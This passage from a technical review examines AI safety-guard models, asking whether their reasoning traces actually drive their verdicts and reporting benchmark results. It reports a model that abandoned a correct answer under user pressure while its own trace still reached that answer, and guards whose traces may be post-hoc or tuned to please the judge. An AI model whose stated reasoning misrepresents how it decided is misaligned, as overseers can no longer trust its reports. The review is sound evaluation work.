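Wang and colleagues plot how often each failure occurred but give no rates in the text. A guard they fine-tuned on traces in the ordinary way showed both under- and over-enforcement. Using only highly consistent traces reduced the gap, and the full ConsisGuard method reduced both failures further.

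They also grouped outputs by S_pec and found that F1 fell as consistency fell. Part of this relationship comes from how consistency is scored. The judge sees the message and is instructed to deduct entailment points when the trace misreads the context, for example by treating a sensitive word in educational material as harmful. A wrong verdict can therefore receive a lower entailment score even when it follows perfectly from a mistaken trace. Difficult messages could also lead to both muddled traces and wrong verdicts, without either causing the other.

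The instructions also set a stricter standard for safe verdicts. Reasoning for a safe verdict must rule out every possible harm, whereas one explicit chain of evidence is enough for an unsafe verdict. A short, sensible trace about a soup recipe could therefore lose points because it doesn't explicitly rule out poisoning.

### Filtering traces and aligning activations

Wang and colleagues built their training set from GuardReasoner's messages. They gave DeepSeek-R1 each message with its correct label and a policy covering 25 risk categories, and it wrote a trace. The traces are therefore label-conditioned, and Islam and colleagues describe training on such traces as a common way to build reasoning guards. The judge scored every trace, and Wang and colleagues kept only those with an S_pec above a threshold.

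This filter removes traces that cite an irrelevant rule or don't justify the label. But DeepSeek-R1 already had the label when it generated the remaining traces, and the filter may favour the most smoothly argued ones.

A guard trained on consistent traces might still compute its verdict by a separate route. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues worked on the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They used causal tracing, which estimates how much individual components affect an output, to find one set of heads involved in writing the trace and another involved in choosing the verdict. They summed each set's average activity to get two vectors, v_R for reasoning and v_Y for the verdict, and used highly consistent examples to get a fixed reference for each, v_R\* and v_Y\*.

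If a = v_R − v_R\* and b = v_Y − v_Y\*, the extra training loss is:

‖a‖² + ‖b‖² + η‖b − a‖²

The first two terms pull each vector towards its reference. The third, with weight η, preserves the relation between the vectors. It is zero if both vectors miss their references by the same amount in the same direction, and 4η‖a‖² if they miss by the same amount in opposite directions. Another loss term keeps the guard close to the version trained on traces alone.

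Aligning the heads identified by causal tracing helped more than aligning randomly chosen heads or the model's last layer, so the choice of heads seems to matter. But the loss works on average activity, making the guard's internal state resemble the state found in consistent examples. It doesn't measure whether a different trace for the same message would lead to a different verdict.

Islam and colleagues suggest a simpler way to connect the trace and the verdict. They argue that an error in the final label matters more than a small error in the reasoning, so training should focus on predicting the label from the reasoning. Their model generates its own training traces, so it has less to learn from the reasoning text.

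### What each part added

These are the results for the 7B model, built on Qwen2.5. The F1 scores are averages over five prompt benchmarks and five response benchmarks.

| Training | Prompt F1 | Prompt S_pec | Response F1 | Response S_pec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard training | 69.94 | 8.02 | 68.05 | 8.42 |
| Without trace distillation | 75.90 | 9.13 | 77.85 | 9.30 |
| Without activation alignment | 81.10 | 9.11 | 80.78 | 9.09 |
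| Full ConsisGuard | 81.58 | 9.39 | 81.65 | 9.41 |

Trace distillation contributes much more to accuracy than alignment does. F1 on prompts drops by 5.7 points without trace distillation and by 0.5 without alignment. The two matter about equally for consistency on prompts, but alignment matters more on responses. The version without trace distillation is at least as consistent as the version without alignment, although its F1 is 3 to 5 points lower, so lower accuracy doesn't always mean lower consistency.

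Wang and colleagues also tried filtering the traces by only one of the two scores. F1 on prompts fell from 81.58 to 79.90 without the grounding score, but only to 80.88 without the entailment score. Whether a training trace applies the right rule seems to matter more for accuracy than how well it supports its label.

The full guard is only slightly more accurate than GuardReasoner 8B, scoring 81.58 against 80.82 on prompts and 81.65 against 81.22 on responses. The paper doesn't report how much these scores would vary between training runs. This small lead may come from the base model. When Wang and colleagues applied their method to Llama 3.1 8B, the model underneath GuardReasoner 8B, it scored slightly below GuardReasoner on both prompts (80.59) and responses (80.86). The same is true of the 3B Llama versions.

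So the method doesn't appear to make a guard more accurate than GuardReasoner's own training does. It could still make the guard more consistent, which would be useful, but the paper reports S_pec only for its own variants and their base models, so we can't tell how often GuardReasoner contradicts itself.

### Consistent and still post-hoc

The highest S_pec in the study came from a variant in which Wang and colleagues replaced ConsisGuard's alignment with DPO, the preference training that GuardReasoner also used. On prompts, this variant had an S_pec of 9.65 and an F1 of 80.69, against 9.36 and 81.58 for ConsisGuard in the same comparison. On responses, the DPO variant again had a higher S_pec (9.71 against 9.42) and a lower F1.

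The 0.29 lead in S_pec may not mean much. The judge's average for the untrained 7B model on prompts is 8.02 in one of the paper's comparisons and 8.39 in another, a gap of 0.37, although the F1 is identical.

Wang and colleagues argue that preference training improves surface consistency but does less to align the internal vectors. That is probably true, but their method trains directly on those vectors, so its better alignment isn't independent evidence that the verdict depends on the trace.

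A high S_pec can't provide that evidence either, because a post-hoc trace can fit its verdict perfectly. If Na is right that guards decide first and then justify the decision, their traces and verdicts should agree nearly all the time.

Contradictions between a trace and its verdict are more informative than agreement. If a guard's trace concludes that a request violates the privacy rule but the guard outputs "safe", the verdict can't simply have been taken from that conclusion. A low entailment score is therefore evidence against this kind of dependence, while a high score is compatible with the trace influencing the verdict or the verdict influencing the trace.

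The scoring is also circular. The same procedure selects the training traces and grades the guard trained on them, so the guard may partly be learning to write text that the judge scores highly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be biased, and they recommend checks by people and by several models.

### How well models judge reasoning

Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, tested how reliably a model can spot broken reasoning. They took 450 maths solutions in which people had approved every step, and had a model rewrite one step in the middle so that it sounded plausible but no longer followed. In one task, a judge saw the solution up to a given step and had to decide whether that step followed. In another, the judge saw the whole solution and had to find the bad step. They also ran both tasks on the original solutions to count false alarms.

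| Judge | Bad step caught | False alarms on good steps | Bad step located in full solution | False alarms on good solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

The judges usually noticed a bad step when asked about it directly. When checking whole solutions, they reported errors in 40% to 55% of those that had none.

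False alarms like these would inflate an estimate of how often a guard contradicts itself. Suppose 50 of a guard's 1,000 outputs are real contradictions and the judge performs like o4-mini on single steps. It would catch 46 of them and wrongly flag about 99 of the other 950. The measured rate would be 14.5% instead of 5%, and about two-thirds of the flagged outputs would contain no contradiction.

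The judges were also too generous about missing steps. When Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the middle steps, the judges' average completeness scores were between 2.9 and 3.3 out of 4, compared with an average of 2.2 from GPT-4.1 when it could see what was missing. A judge could therefore give too much credit to a trace that jumps from "the user mentions medicine" to "so this is unsafe".

Guards' traces may be harder to judge than maths because they contain almost no mathematical symbols, and the errors that o4-mini missed tended to be in steps with fewer symbols. But they are easier in another respect, because a flat contradiction between a trace and a binary verdict should be much more obvious than a subtle slip in algebra. Model judges are probably better at counting cases of under- and over-enforcement than at deciding whether a trace deserves a 9 or a 10.

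### Correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer

General reasoning models also give answers that contradict their traces, especially when challenged. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked models a question and then challenged the answer eight times without new evidence. Some challenges only expressed doubt, while others appealed to experts or suggested a wrong answer. Qwen3-32B, one of the tested models, also identified the answer each trace had reached, without seeing the question or the correct answer.

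In one conversation, Qwen3-32B correctly answered C to a question about where tonsil tissue is found. The user asked, "Are you sure?" The model worked through the question again and wrote in its trace that the answer was C, then told the user the answer was D.

Li and colleagues examined the first point where each correct answer turned wrong. With Qwen's thinking mode on, the trace still reached the correct answer in 50.7% of cases on one set of multiple-choice questions and 50.0% on another. With thinking off, the figures were 12.8% and 14.6%. They conclude that reasoning creates the gap between what the model works out and what it answers.

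The overall rates suggest a milder conclusion, that thinking prevented many ordinary mistakes while adding a few contradictions. On the first set of questions, 12.0% of answers turned wrong with thinking on, compared with 30.1% with it off. The answer turned wrong while the trace was still right in about 6 of every 100 questions with thinking on, compared with 4 with it off. Cases in which the reasoning had also gone wrong fell from about 26 per 100 with thinking off to 6 with it on.

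Because Qwen was judging its own traces, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o reread 100 of the contradictory ones. GPT-4o extracted the same answer as Qwen from 86, gave no answer for 13 and a different answer for one. This suggests that few of the contradictions are reading errors. The task is simpler than the one in *C2-Faith* because the model only has to find the trace's conclusion, not check its logic.

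An operator could replace a guard's verdict with the trace's conclusion whenever the two conflict, but would need to check on labelled messages that the trace is right more often. In a two-way decision, exactly one of them is right, and the low F1 that Wang and colleagues found among inconsistent outputs hints that it may often be the trace. But when Li and colleagues had the model rewrite its answer to match the trace's conclusion, accuracy fell by 2.6 points on one set and 1.7 on the other. On the first set, 56% of the rewrites did harm and only 13% corrected a mistake. They attribute this to traces written under pressure also discussing the user's wrong suggestion, which the model often picked up when it rewrote the answer. Replacing the verdict directly would avoid that rewriting step.

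Guards don't normally argue with users, so these rates can't be applied to them. The messages they read can still contain pressure, such as insistence that a request is purely educational. The contradictions were much rarer in a Gemma model that wrote its reasoning as part of its answer (19% to 22% of wrong turns) than in gpt-oss-20b, which uses a separate reasoning channel (53% to 86%). The evidence for this difference is thin, because each result is based on between 9 and 21 wrong turns. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also has a separate channel, so it is a natural guard to test.

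### AdaGuard's graded traces

Kazemi Rad and colleagues also filter their training traces, but differ from ConsisGuard in two useful ways. Gemma-4-31B wrote AdaGuard's traces from the message and the policies without being given the correct label, so it had to reach a verdict itself. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, then graded each trace from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including its logic, the correctness of the verdict and whether the reasoning stuck to the policy. A trace needed at least 4 on every criterion, so a well-grounded trace with a contradictory verdict couldn't pass on its average score. If a trace failed, Gemma tried again with the grader's comments.

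To check the grader, one person independently scored 82 traces. The person and the grader agreed on 85% to 93% of pass/fail decisions, depending on the criterion, but almost all of this agreement was on traces that both passed. For logic, the published accuracy and F1 figures imply that both passed 70 traces, both failed 2, and they disagreed about the other 10. The other criteria look similar, with 2 to 4 traces that both failed. The check therefore shows that the grader usually accepts reasoning that a person would accept, but it provides very little evidence that the grader can do a filter's job of catching bad reasoning.

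AdaGuard's reinforcement learning also grades the reasoning. When reasoning corrects a verdict that would otherwise have been wrong, the basic reward of 1.5 is multiplied by a number from 0.5 to 1.5, depending on the grade. A sound trace can earn 2.25, while a muddled one that still reaches the right verdict can earn as little as 0.75. GuardReasoner's preference training treated those two cases the same. Good reasoning never reduces the penalty for a wrong verdict, so training doesn't reward persuasive arguments for mistakes.

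Grading the reasoning had an unclear effect on accuracy. When Kazemi Rad and colleagues added the grade to the reward that compares verdicts with and without reasoning, F1 rose from 78.1 to 80.0. The guard also reasoned about 37% of policies instead of 25%, which could account for the gain. Versions trained without that comparison also scored around 80, by reasoning about every policy.

The same training run gives an unusually direct measure of how often writing a trace changes a guard's verdict. By the end, the Gemma-based AdaGuard selected reasoning for roughly half of the policies in a validation set. In about 23% of those cases, the verdict was wrong without reasoning and right with it, and in about 17% the reverse was true. The verdict therefore differed about 40% of the time, but the net gain was only about 6 percentage points. For a second guard, built on a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron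 model, reasoning corrected the verdict in 20% of such cases and made it wrong in 18%.

That is far from the 5% that Na measured by resampling GuardReasoner's traces. AdaGuard had flagged these policies as difficult, and some of the verdicts might have changed between two runs even without any reasoning. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a guard's verdict is nearly always settled before it writes its trace, at least for a guard that learned to reason only on hard cases.

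## Whether the verdict follows the policy: removing rules and naming the broken ones

Wang and colleagues used a model to judge whether a trace applied the right rule, and such judges make many mistakes. A tester can avoid reading the trace by keeping the message fixed, changing the policy, and seeing whether the verdict changes. On the pet owners' forum, the post asking whether two tablets would hurt Biscuit breaks rule M1, which forbids asking what dose to give an animal. If the forum deletes M1, a guard that applies the policy should let the post through, while one that has only learned to flag posts about tablets will keep flagging it.

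Another check is to have the guard list every rule that a message breaks. A guard can often get "unsafe" right by guessing, but it has almost no chance of guessing which six of thirty rules a message breaks.

### DynaGuard and its two modes

Much of the rule-removal evidence concerns DynaGuard, a guard model from the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One (Hoover, Baherwani et al., 2025). It is trained to read a list of rules and a conversation, then output "pass" or "fail". Many of the rules are unrelated to safety in the usual sense. One forbids a chatbot from giving discounts, and another limits returns to orders from the last 60 days.

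DynaGuard combined about 5,000 rules into 40,000 policies and had language models write conversations to go with them. GPT-4o then labelled each conversation one rule at a time, because models judge single rules better than long lists. The DynaGuard model has the harder task of checking the whole list at once. Its test set, DynaBench, has 543 conversations based on hand-written scenarios, with an average of 13.8 rules each, none of them from the training set.

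A third of the fine-tuning examples included traces, and a round of reinforcement learning followed. The operator starts the guard's output with one of two tags, which makes it either reason first or answer at once with an optional explanation afterwards.

Reasoning made little difference on DynaBench, where the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 was 73.1 with it and 72.5 without. A 4-billion-parameter model trained only on labels scored 75.9, and one also trained on traces and with reinforcement learning scored 75.4. Neither 4-billion-parameter model was trained on ordinary safety data, but the second did much better on it, scoring 68.0 on WildGuard's test while the labels-only model scored 53.2. The second model's training added both traces and reinforcement learning, so either could have produced the gain.

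Hoover and colleagues also ran GuardReasoner 8B on DynaBench, where its F1 was 22.0 with its trace and 51.1 without. That is a large effect for a trace that Na considers post-hoc. A plausible explanation is that GuardReasoner learned to write about harm, so it writes that nothing is wrong when a chatbot offers a forbidden but harmless discount. The higher score without the trace doesn't show that the guard then applies the rules, because if half the conversations break a rule, a guard that flags every conversation scores 67. Removing the trace may just have made GuardReasoner flag more conversations, which is the kind of disturbance that Mendi and Bent warn about.

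### Deleting only the broken rule

In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) used rule removal to argue for their own guard, the Latent Policy Guardrail, which does most of its reasoning in internal states. They tested DynaGuard 8B and a general model, Qwen3-4B, with thinking off and on.

Removing the entire policy made all three classifiers pass nearly everything, and F1 fell below 6, so the verdicts depended on having some policy. The next test used conversations that broke at least one rule and deleted only the broken rules, which should change the verdict to "safe".

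| Model | F1 with the full policy | Verdict became safe after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.9 | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 55.1 | 82% |
| DynaGuard 8B | 56.6 | 36% |

In 64% of cases, DynaGuard still failed a conversation that broke none of the remaining rules. It may have learned what rule-breaking tends to look like. Some of its training conversations show a user pressing a chatbot to bend the rules, and a guard could respond to that pressure without checking which rule applies.

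The percentages are less reliable than they appear because Li and colleagues don't state which conversations the percentages cover. They probably cover only those the model had originally flagged correctly. If the test used DynaBench's 543 conversations, the published accuracy and F1 imply about 37 correctly flagged conversations for Qwen3-4B, 117 for the thinking version and 100 for DynaGuard. On those counts, Qwen3-4B can't have switched its verdict on 64% of all the rule-breaking conversations, since there were at least 117 of them and it had flagged only 37.

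On that reading, the 64% has a margin of error of about 15 points. The 18-point advantage of thinking is only just larger than chance could explain. DynaGuard's deficit is clearer, but some of it may come from how readily each model flags anything. Qwen3-4B passes almost everything, so it probably flagged only blatant violations, and any change to the policy might switch its verdict back to "safe". DynaGuard flags more readily, so it has to shift further to return to "safe". This difference can't explain the thinking model's 82%, because that model flagged even more than DynaGuard.

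As a control, the probe also needs to delete a rule that the conversation doesn't break and check that the verdict stays "unsafe". Li and colleagues don't report this control. Without it, a model that labeled every conversation "safe" whenever the list of rules got shorter would score 100%.

Li and colleagues conclude that training DynaGuard on policies "eroded" an ability that the general models kept. That is possible, but they didn't run the probe on Qwen3-8B, the model DynaGuard 8B started from, and a comparison with a smaller related model can't show what the training removed.

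### Whether DynaGuard was reasoning

Li and colleagues call DynaGuard a non-reasoning guard, but they never state which mode the 8B model ran in. The 8B model took between 1.1 and 1.5 seconds per example, while the 4B model took about 0.2 seconds, a larger gap than doubling a model's size should cause.

GuardReasoner 8B took about 4 seconds on the same hardware. If GuardReasoner generated its usual 260 or so tokens, DynaGuard 8B had time to generate roughly 70 to 100, far more than a one-word verdict needs. Those tokens could have been a trace before the verdict or an explanation after it.

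The meaning of the 36% depends on whether DynaGuard answered first or reasoned first. If it answered first, the fair comparison is Qwen3-4B with thinking off, and the 36% reflects a weak label-only mode. If it reasoned first, it wrote several sentences about the rules and still marked conversations as violations when they broke none of them, which would be a much more serious problem for anyone who trusts traces. Running the public model in both modes would settle this easily. For now, only the two Qwen results compare reasoning with no reasoning, and even there the thinking version may have had extra training, since Li and colleagues describe it as an extension of the other.

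### Reordering the rules

The order of the rules shouldn't change the verdict unless the policy gives that order a meaning. Li and colleagues tested this on 2,000 examples from GuardSet-X, a benchmark in which exactly one rule decides each label. They presented the rules in the original order, in reverse and at random, and measured consistency, the share of examples whose verdict stayed the same.

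| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, reordered | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% ± 40.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% ± 31.1 |
| GuardReasoner 3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% ± 47.5 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% ± 33.9 |

Li and colleagues read the large standard deviations as a sign that many verdicts flip arbitrarily. They are no such thing. If each example scores 1 when the verdict holds and 0 when it doesn't, and a share p of them hold, the standard deviation has to be:

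√(p × (1 − p))

For Qwen3-4B, √(0.796 × 0.204) is 0.403, which matches the published standard deviation, and the other three match as well. The standard deviations therefore add no information beyond the averages. The uncertainty in each average is much smaller, at about one percentage point for 2,000 examples.

On average, DynaGuard changed fewer verdicts than Qwen3-4B but lost the most accuracy, so its changes must mostly have turned right verdicts into wrong ones. GuardReasoner changed a third of its verdicts and became more accurate, which suggests that it was barely applying the policy. Thinking made Qwen3-4B's verdicts steadier by nearly 10 points and kept its accuracy stable.

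In a harsher test, Li and colleagues combined both changes, shuffling the rules for half of the DynaBench examples and deleting the broken rules from 30% of the rule-breaking ones. DynaGuard 4B's accuracy fell from 71.8% to 59.5%, while the thinking Qwen model's fell only from 67.4% to 65.0%. The 4B model's short running time fits its answer-first mode, so its drop is better evidence than the 8B result that DynaGuard is fragile when it doesn't reason. Li and colleagues' own guard lost 1.7 points, but they had trained it on freshly shuffled rule lists.

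In the UMIACS article *UMD and Capital One Team Reinvent AI Guardrails*, DynaGuard's developers acknowledge that there is "still brittleness in getting guardian models to reliably incorporate custom policies".

### The same image under two policies

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies images and swaps rules, whereas Li and colleagues deleted them. Its benchmark has 265 images and 2,000 combinations of image and policy. A medical policy might allow nudity in a teaching photograph that a family policy blocks. Of the images, 262 appear under at least one policy that allows them and at least one that blocks them.

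Three models described each image with factual attributes, such as whether it shows a real weapon. Fixed rules then turned the attributes into labels, so the models never judged whether an image was acceptable. People who labelled the images independently matched these labels about 89% of the time, so some of the labels are debatable.

The main measure, the Policy Shift Score, uses pairs of policies that require opposite verdicts on the same image for the same kind of risk. A guard gets credit for a pair only if both verdicts are right. Random guessing would score about 25%, and a guard whose verdict on an image never changed with the policy would score zero.

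| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL 3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 57.9 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3.5 35B, thinking off | 48.1 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3.5 35B, thinking on | 52.4 | 29.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard 7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

The 3B version of GuardReasoner-VL, which writes a reasoning trace, has a higher F1 than GPT-5.4. But it scores far below chance on the pairs, which means it nearly always gives an image the same verdict under both policies. An F1 near 60 is evidently a poor indicator of whether a guard's verdict depends on its rules.

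Thinking helped the general Qwen models follow a change of policy. For the 4-billion-parameter version, it raised the Policy Shift Score from 4.4 to 17.8, but F1 fell from 47.4 to 31.6 and the time per image rose from about 0.1 to 20 seconds.

Thinking before answering lowered the scores of the guards that Song and colleagues trained themselves. After the first stage of training, their 7B guard had an F1 of 64.0 and a Policy Shift Score of about 51 if it had learned to think first, compared with 72.9 and about 70 if it had learned to answer immediately. The F1 gap grew to 12 points after the second stage, but that comparison is confounded because the thinking guard was trained with reinforcement learning and the other with a different, pair-based method.

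That method is a direct way of making a verdict depend on the policy. Take one image, a policy q⁺ that blocks it and a policy q⁻ that allows it. If s is the model's score for "unsafe", the extra loss is:

max(0, m − [s(q⁺) − s(q⁻)])

The loss reaches zero only when the score under the blocking policy exceeds the score under the allowing policy by at least the margin m. A guard that ignores the policy gives the same score under both, so its loss is always m. When Song and colleagues trained on the same kind of examples without this term, F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2. So a guard can learn to follow a policy without writing any reasons, if its training loss penalizes it for failing to.

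Training on a single policy seems to have the opposite effect. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) labelled one set of images under five policies, ranging from one that allows everything to one that forbids even a kiss. They found that guards trained on one policy did badly on the others and partly lost the ability to follow instructions. When Song and colleagues ran this test, an ordinary Qwen 7B model scored 48.7, higher than all six existing guards they tried, while PolicyShiftGuard 7B scored 61.7. This partly supports Li and colleagues' suspicion about erosion, though these guards had much narrower training than DynaGuard.

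### SafePyramid's three levels

In June 2026, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, published a benchmark that makes a guard name every rule a conversation breaks. It has 1,000 conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. An invented policy for a pet shop's chatbot shows how the first two levels work:

```
LEVEL 0
R1  Do not state a dose for an animal.
R2  Do not discuss medicine without mentioning a vet.
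R3  Do not recommend buying medicine abroad.
```

LEVEL 1 adds
R4  If the user quotes a vet's prescription, R1 is waived.
    Instead, keep to the prescribed dose. Failing to do so
    violates R4.
R5  If the animal is pregnant, R2 also requires a warning
    about the litter. Without it, R2 is violated.
```

Biscuit's owner quotes a prescription for one tablet a day and asks about giving two. The chatbot replies that two should be fine and suggests ringing the vet if the limp continues.

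At level 0, the chatbot has broken only R1, and R3 is a distraction. At level 1, the quoted prescription triggers the exception in R4, which waives R1. But the chatbot went beyond the prescribed dose, so it has broken R4. R5 doesn't apply because Biscuit isn't pregnant. The correct answer changes from R1 to R4, although the conversation is the same and "unsafe" would be the right overall verdict at both levels.

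Level 2 states rules of this kind in an invented vocabulary. The policy might define a "Fixed Measure" as any stated amount of a substance and "Anchored Standing" as the state of a conversation once the user has quoted a practitioner. It would forbid a Fixed Measure outside Anchored Standing. A guard can't rely on general ideas about safety, because the rules make no sense without the definitions.

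The real policies are much longer, averaging 16 rules at level 0, 29 at level 1 and 33 at level 2, with about six broken rules per conversation. Zhang and colleagues tested ten general models and five guards. Some guards can only give a verdict, so in a second version of the test the guard judged one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions and definitions supplied. These are the percentages of conversations for which the list of broken rules was exactly right:

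| Model | Test | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Whole policy | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Whole policy | 36.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | One rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
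| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | One rule at a time | 37.5 | 28.4 | 5.2 |
| FlexGuard 8B | One rule at a time | 26.7 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| DynaGuard 8B | One rule at a time | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| ShieldLM 14B | One rule at a time | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The scores leave out conversations that a model refused to process, which made up 7.9% of the whole-policy test for GPT-5.5. The scores are also for models from mid-2026, and newer ones may do better.

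### How bad the scores are

Exact match is a strict standard, because a mistake on one of the 33 rules counts as a failure. Zhang and colleagues also report a rule disagreement rate, which divides the number of rules the guard wrongly added or left out by the number of rules in either the guard's list or the correct one. If the correct list is rules 1, 4 and 5 and the guard lists 1, 4 and 6, the rate is two out of four, or 50%.

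GPT-5.5's rates on the whole-policy test were 10.3%, 15.3% and 30.8%. That works out at roughly 0.6 mistakes per conversation at level 0, 1.0 at level 1 and 2.5 at level 2. Divided by the length of the policies, it comes to about 4 mistakes per 100 rules at each of the first two levels and 7 or 8 at the third. So most of GPT-5.5's fall from 54.0% to 35.3% could come simply from the longer list, while level 2 is harder rule by rule. (This flatters the model slightly at level 1, because rules like R5 only modify other rules and never belong on the list themselves.)

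Errors in the answer key also matter more under this standard. Four language models wrote the material and checked one another's labels, and human experts agreed with more than 90% of the sample they reviewed. If each label at level 2 had a 1% chance of being wrong, about 28% of the answer lists would contain a mistake, so a perfect guard would score about 72%. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how well people do on the task.

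Even so, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b fell from 38.6% to 2.0% when the rules interacted. It seems to have struggled to find which of the 29 rules affected which others, since it scored 42.3% when it judged each rule separately with the relevant exceptions beside it. An operator could split up a policy in the same way, but would have to work out the connections in advance and pay for 29 calls per conversation.

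DynaGuard did badly even with single rules. Its level 0 results imply that it got roughly one judgment in five wrong. This may be partly because Hoover and colleagues trained it mostly on short conversations, with a median of two turns, while SafePyramid's conversations average about 13.

### What reasoning added

Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 at its lowest and highest reasoning effort, using a looser score that also counts lists with a few mistakes. High effort barely changed this score at level 0, but raised it by 5.5 points at level 1 and 14.5 at level 2. The rule disagreement rate at level 2 fell by 15.7 points, so it must have been around 46% at low effort.

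This is one of the clearest signs that reasoning helps with unfamiliar rules, and it agrees with Sreedhar and colleagues' CoSA results. However, the test used a single general model and compared more reasoning with less, with no run in which reasoning was off.

Working in explicit steps also helped. On 900 of the cases, Claude Opus 4.7 got 33.3% of the level 1 lists exactly right by itself and 41.1% when run in Claude Code, software that lets a model break up a task and check its work. At level 2, the gain was only one percentage point.

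The gpt-oss-safeguard models and FlexGuard reason before they answer, ShieldLM gives its analysis afterwards, and DynaGuard can do either. The guards that reason first did best, but the guards also differ in size, age and training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning first.

### Convincing reasons for the wrong rule

Zhang and colleagues examined samples of GPT-5.5's mistakes along with its stated reasons. The samples show how a trace can cite a rule and be wrong about it.

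In one conversation, a user asked whether an AI that wrote most of a paper should be a co-author. The chatbot answered that some might argue it deserves credit, but that most academic guidelines rule it out. The policy forbade suggesting that the amount of text an AI wrote could qualify it for co-authorship. GPT-5.5 listed this rule as broken and cited the words about deserving credit. Both the rule and the cited words were real, but the chatbot was reporting other people's view and went on to reject it. In 54% of the sampled errors on rules like R1 and R2, the model similarly matched a phrase without checking who held the view or whether the rule's conditions applied.

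In another case, the policy forbade giving *exact* deadlines for deleting biometric data. The chatbot had said to delete the data "after the event, perhaps". GPT-5.5 counted that as a violation and left the word "exact" out of its reasoning. Overlooked qualifiers like this accounted for 58% of the sampled errors on distracting rules.

Both conversations broke five or six other rules, so an overall verdict of "unsafe" would have been correct, and an ordinary benchmark would have counted both as successes.

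The most common failure with exceptions was applying one whose conditions the conversation didn't meet. GPT-5.5 would respond to a phrase that resembled the trigger and miss the context that ruled it out. In the Biscuit example, this would be like waiving R1 because the owner mentioned a vet, even though there was no prescription. At level 2, GPT-5.5 sometimes listed a modifying rule like R5 as broken in its own right, although it had handled the same kind of rule correctly in plain language at level 1.

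### What a cited rule lets an operator predict

When a trace cites M1, a forum moderator will reasonably expect that relaxing M1 would let similar posts through. Deleting the rule tests that expectation. Even if DynaGuard had named the right rule every time in Li and colleagues' test, the expectation would have failed in 64% of cases. The citations in those cases would have been grounded, because the conversation did break the rule, but deleting the rule didn't change the verdict.

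Deleting rules can't show whether the trace affected the verdict, because the guard still has the policy in its input when it produces the verdict. When the thinking Qwen model switched to "safe", it may have written a new trace that found no broken rule and based its verdict on that, or it may equally have based the verdict directly on the shortened list of rules.

A tester could check whether the verdict follows the policy or the trace by deleting M1 from the policy but keeping the old trace, which says that M1 applies. The verdict follows the trace if it stays "unsafe" and the policy if it changes to "safe". The reverse test would keep M1 and insert a trace that says no rule is broken. None of the benchmark papers reports such a test, although it would add only a few lines of code to what Li and colleagues did.

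SafePyramid grades only the rule numbers, not the text around them. A guard could correctly list R4 for the pet shop's chatbot, support it with a quotation that isn't in the conversation, and still get full marks. A wrong number is more informative. If the guard lists R1 and its trace argues that the chatbot stated a dose, every sentence in the trace may be true, but the prescription had waived that rule. A developer who trusted the trace would stop the chatbot from mentioning any dose, when its actual fault was exceeding the vet's prescription.

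## Guards that keep their reasoning internal or write it afterwards

Several guards from 2026 write little or nothing before the verdict, which makes them much faster than GuardReasoner or ARBITER. Unlike Na's label-only encoder, they are designed to keep some benefits of reasoning, either by reasoning in internal states (latent reasoning) or by adding an explanation after the verdict. An operator who audits such a guard has less text to read, and that text may have little to do with how the guard reached its verdict.

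### ARBITER argues both sides

ARBITER writes its reasoning out in full. It makes the case for each label, compares the two, names a "winner" and outputs the label. If the prompt is unsafe, it then quotes words from the prompt. One of the faster guards is a compressed copy of ARBITER.

Islam and colleagues had the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, write the training traces. The model wrote the two cases separately, in at most 24 tokens each, then received both in random order and compared them in at most 40 tokens. They never gave it the correct label, which avoids the weakness of GuardReasoner's traces, whose first words can reveal the label.

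But it creates another problem. Islam and colleagues set the winner and the final label from the dataset's correct answer, whatever the comparison had concluded. When the untrained model picked the wrong side, the training example therefore argued for one label and ended in the other. AdaGuard's traces also came from a model that hadn't seen the label, but a filter removed those with a wrong verdict. Islam and colleagues instead rely on the loss:

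loss = 0.1 × reasoning + 0.5 × winner + label + quoted words + 0.1 × formatting + 0.2 × alignment

Each of the first five terms is averaged over its own tokens. In ordinary training every token counts equally, so 88 tokens of reasoning would outweigh a one-token label 88 to 1. Here the label counts ten times as much as all the reasoning. The alignment term pushes the model's internal representation of the comparison towards the case for the correct label and away from the case for the other label.

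The trained guard's reasoning still contradicts its final label fairly often. Two people read its traces for 200 prompts, half of them unsafe, and found that the comparison agreed with the label in about 85% of cases. In the other 15%, the label can't simply have come from the comparison's conclusion.

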